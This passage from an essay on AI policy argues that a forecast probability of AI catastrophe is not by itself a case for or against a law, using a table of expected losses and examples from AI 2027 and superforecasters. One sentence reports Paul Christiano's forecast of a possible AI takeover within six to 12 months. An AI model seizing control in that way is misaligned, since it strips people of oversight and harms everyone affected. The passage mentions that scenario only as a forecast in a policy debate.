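An adviser whose predicted dates tend to be too early can still be right to recommend approval, because starting too early does much less harm than starting too late. The same tendency is a stronger reason to doubt a recommendation for the moratorium, where starting too early and starting too late do nearly equal harm. Before dismissing the advice, a minister should ask whether it would change if the predicted date moved by two years.

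Skeptics' advice should also be judged separately from their forecasts. If AI advances much faster than *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, the "no regret" policies it recommends will still have been good ideas.

A broader version of the error is to ignore all forecasts because they aren't decisions. Collier recalls that many people responded to *AI 2027* by asking why they should trust a science-fiction story. Kokotajlo replied that he encourages ordinary forecasting too, and that a detailed story complements it, partly because writing one raises questions nobody had thought to ask. Doubting the story is reasonable, but as Karger argued, a minister who ignores every forecast still relies on an unstated one.

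### Treating a probability as a decision

People who take forecasts seriously can make the final mistake of treating a probability as if it were already a case for or against a law. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. "How likely is a catastrophe?" is a hard question, but it is easier than "Would this law leave us better off?"

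Forecasts and policy advice often come up together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano may have good arguments for both claims, but a listener who accepts the forecast still needs to know why a pause would help, who would enforce it and what its drawbacks would be.

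Suppose everyone agrees on a 10% risk. The expected losses of the four policies still depend on how bad the event would be:

| Policy | Expected loss if the event counts as 100 | Expected loss if it counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 100 |
| Audits | 9.7 | 69.7 |
| Approval | 15 | 60 |
| Moratorium | 29 | 38 |

The moratorium is the worst choice in one column and the best in the other. If it cut the risk by only a tenth, perhaps because developers moved abroad, its expected loss in the last column would be 118, worse than doing nothing.

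People who doubt the danger can misuse a low forecast in the same way, by treating it as a reason to leave AI alone. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. A law that reduced even that risk by a hundredth would prevent about 300,000 deaths on average, and a law that raised it by a hundredth, as some critics fear restrictions would, could cause as many. A forecast of the risk, whether 0.38% or 38%, doesn't show which effect a law would have.

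When somebody cites a probability of catastrophe to argue for or against a bill, the useful reply is to ask how much the bill would change that probability, what drawbacks it would have, and which other policy it is being compared with.
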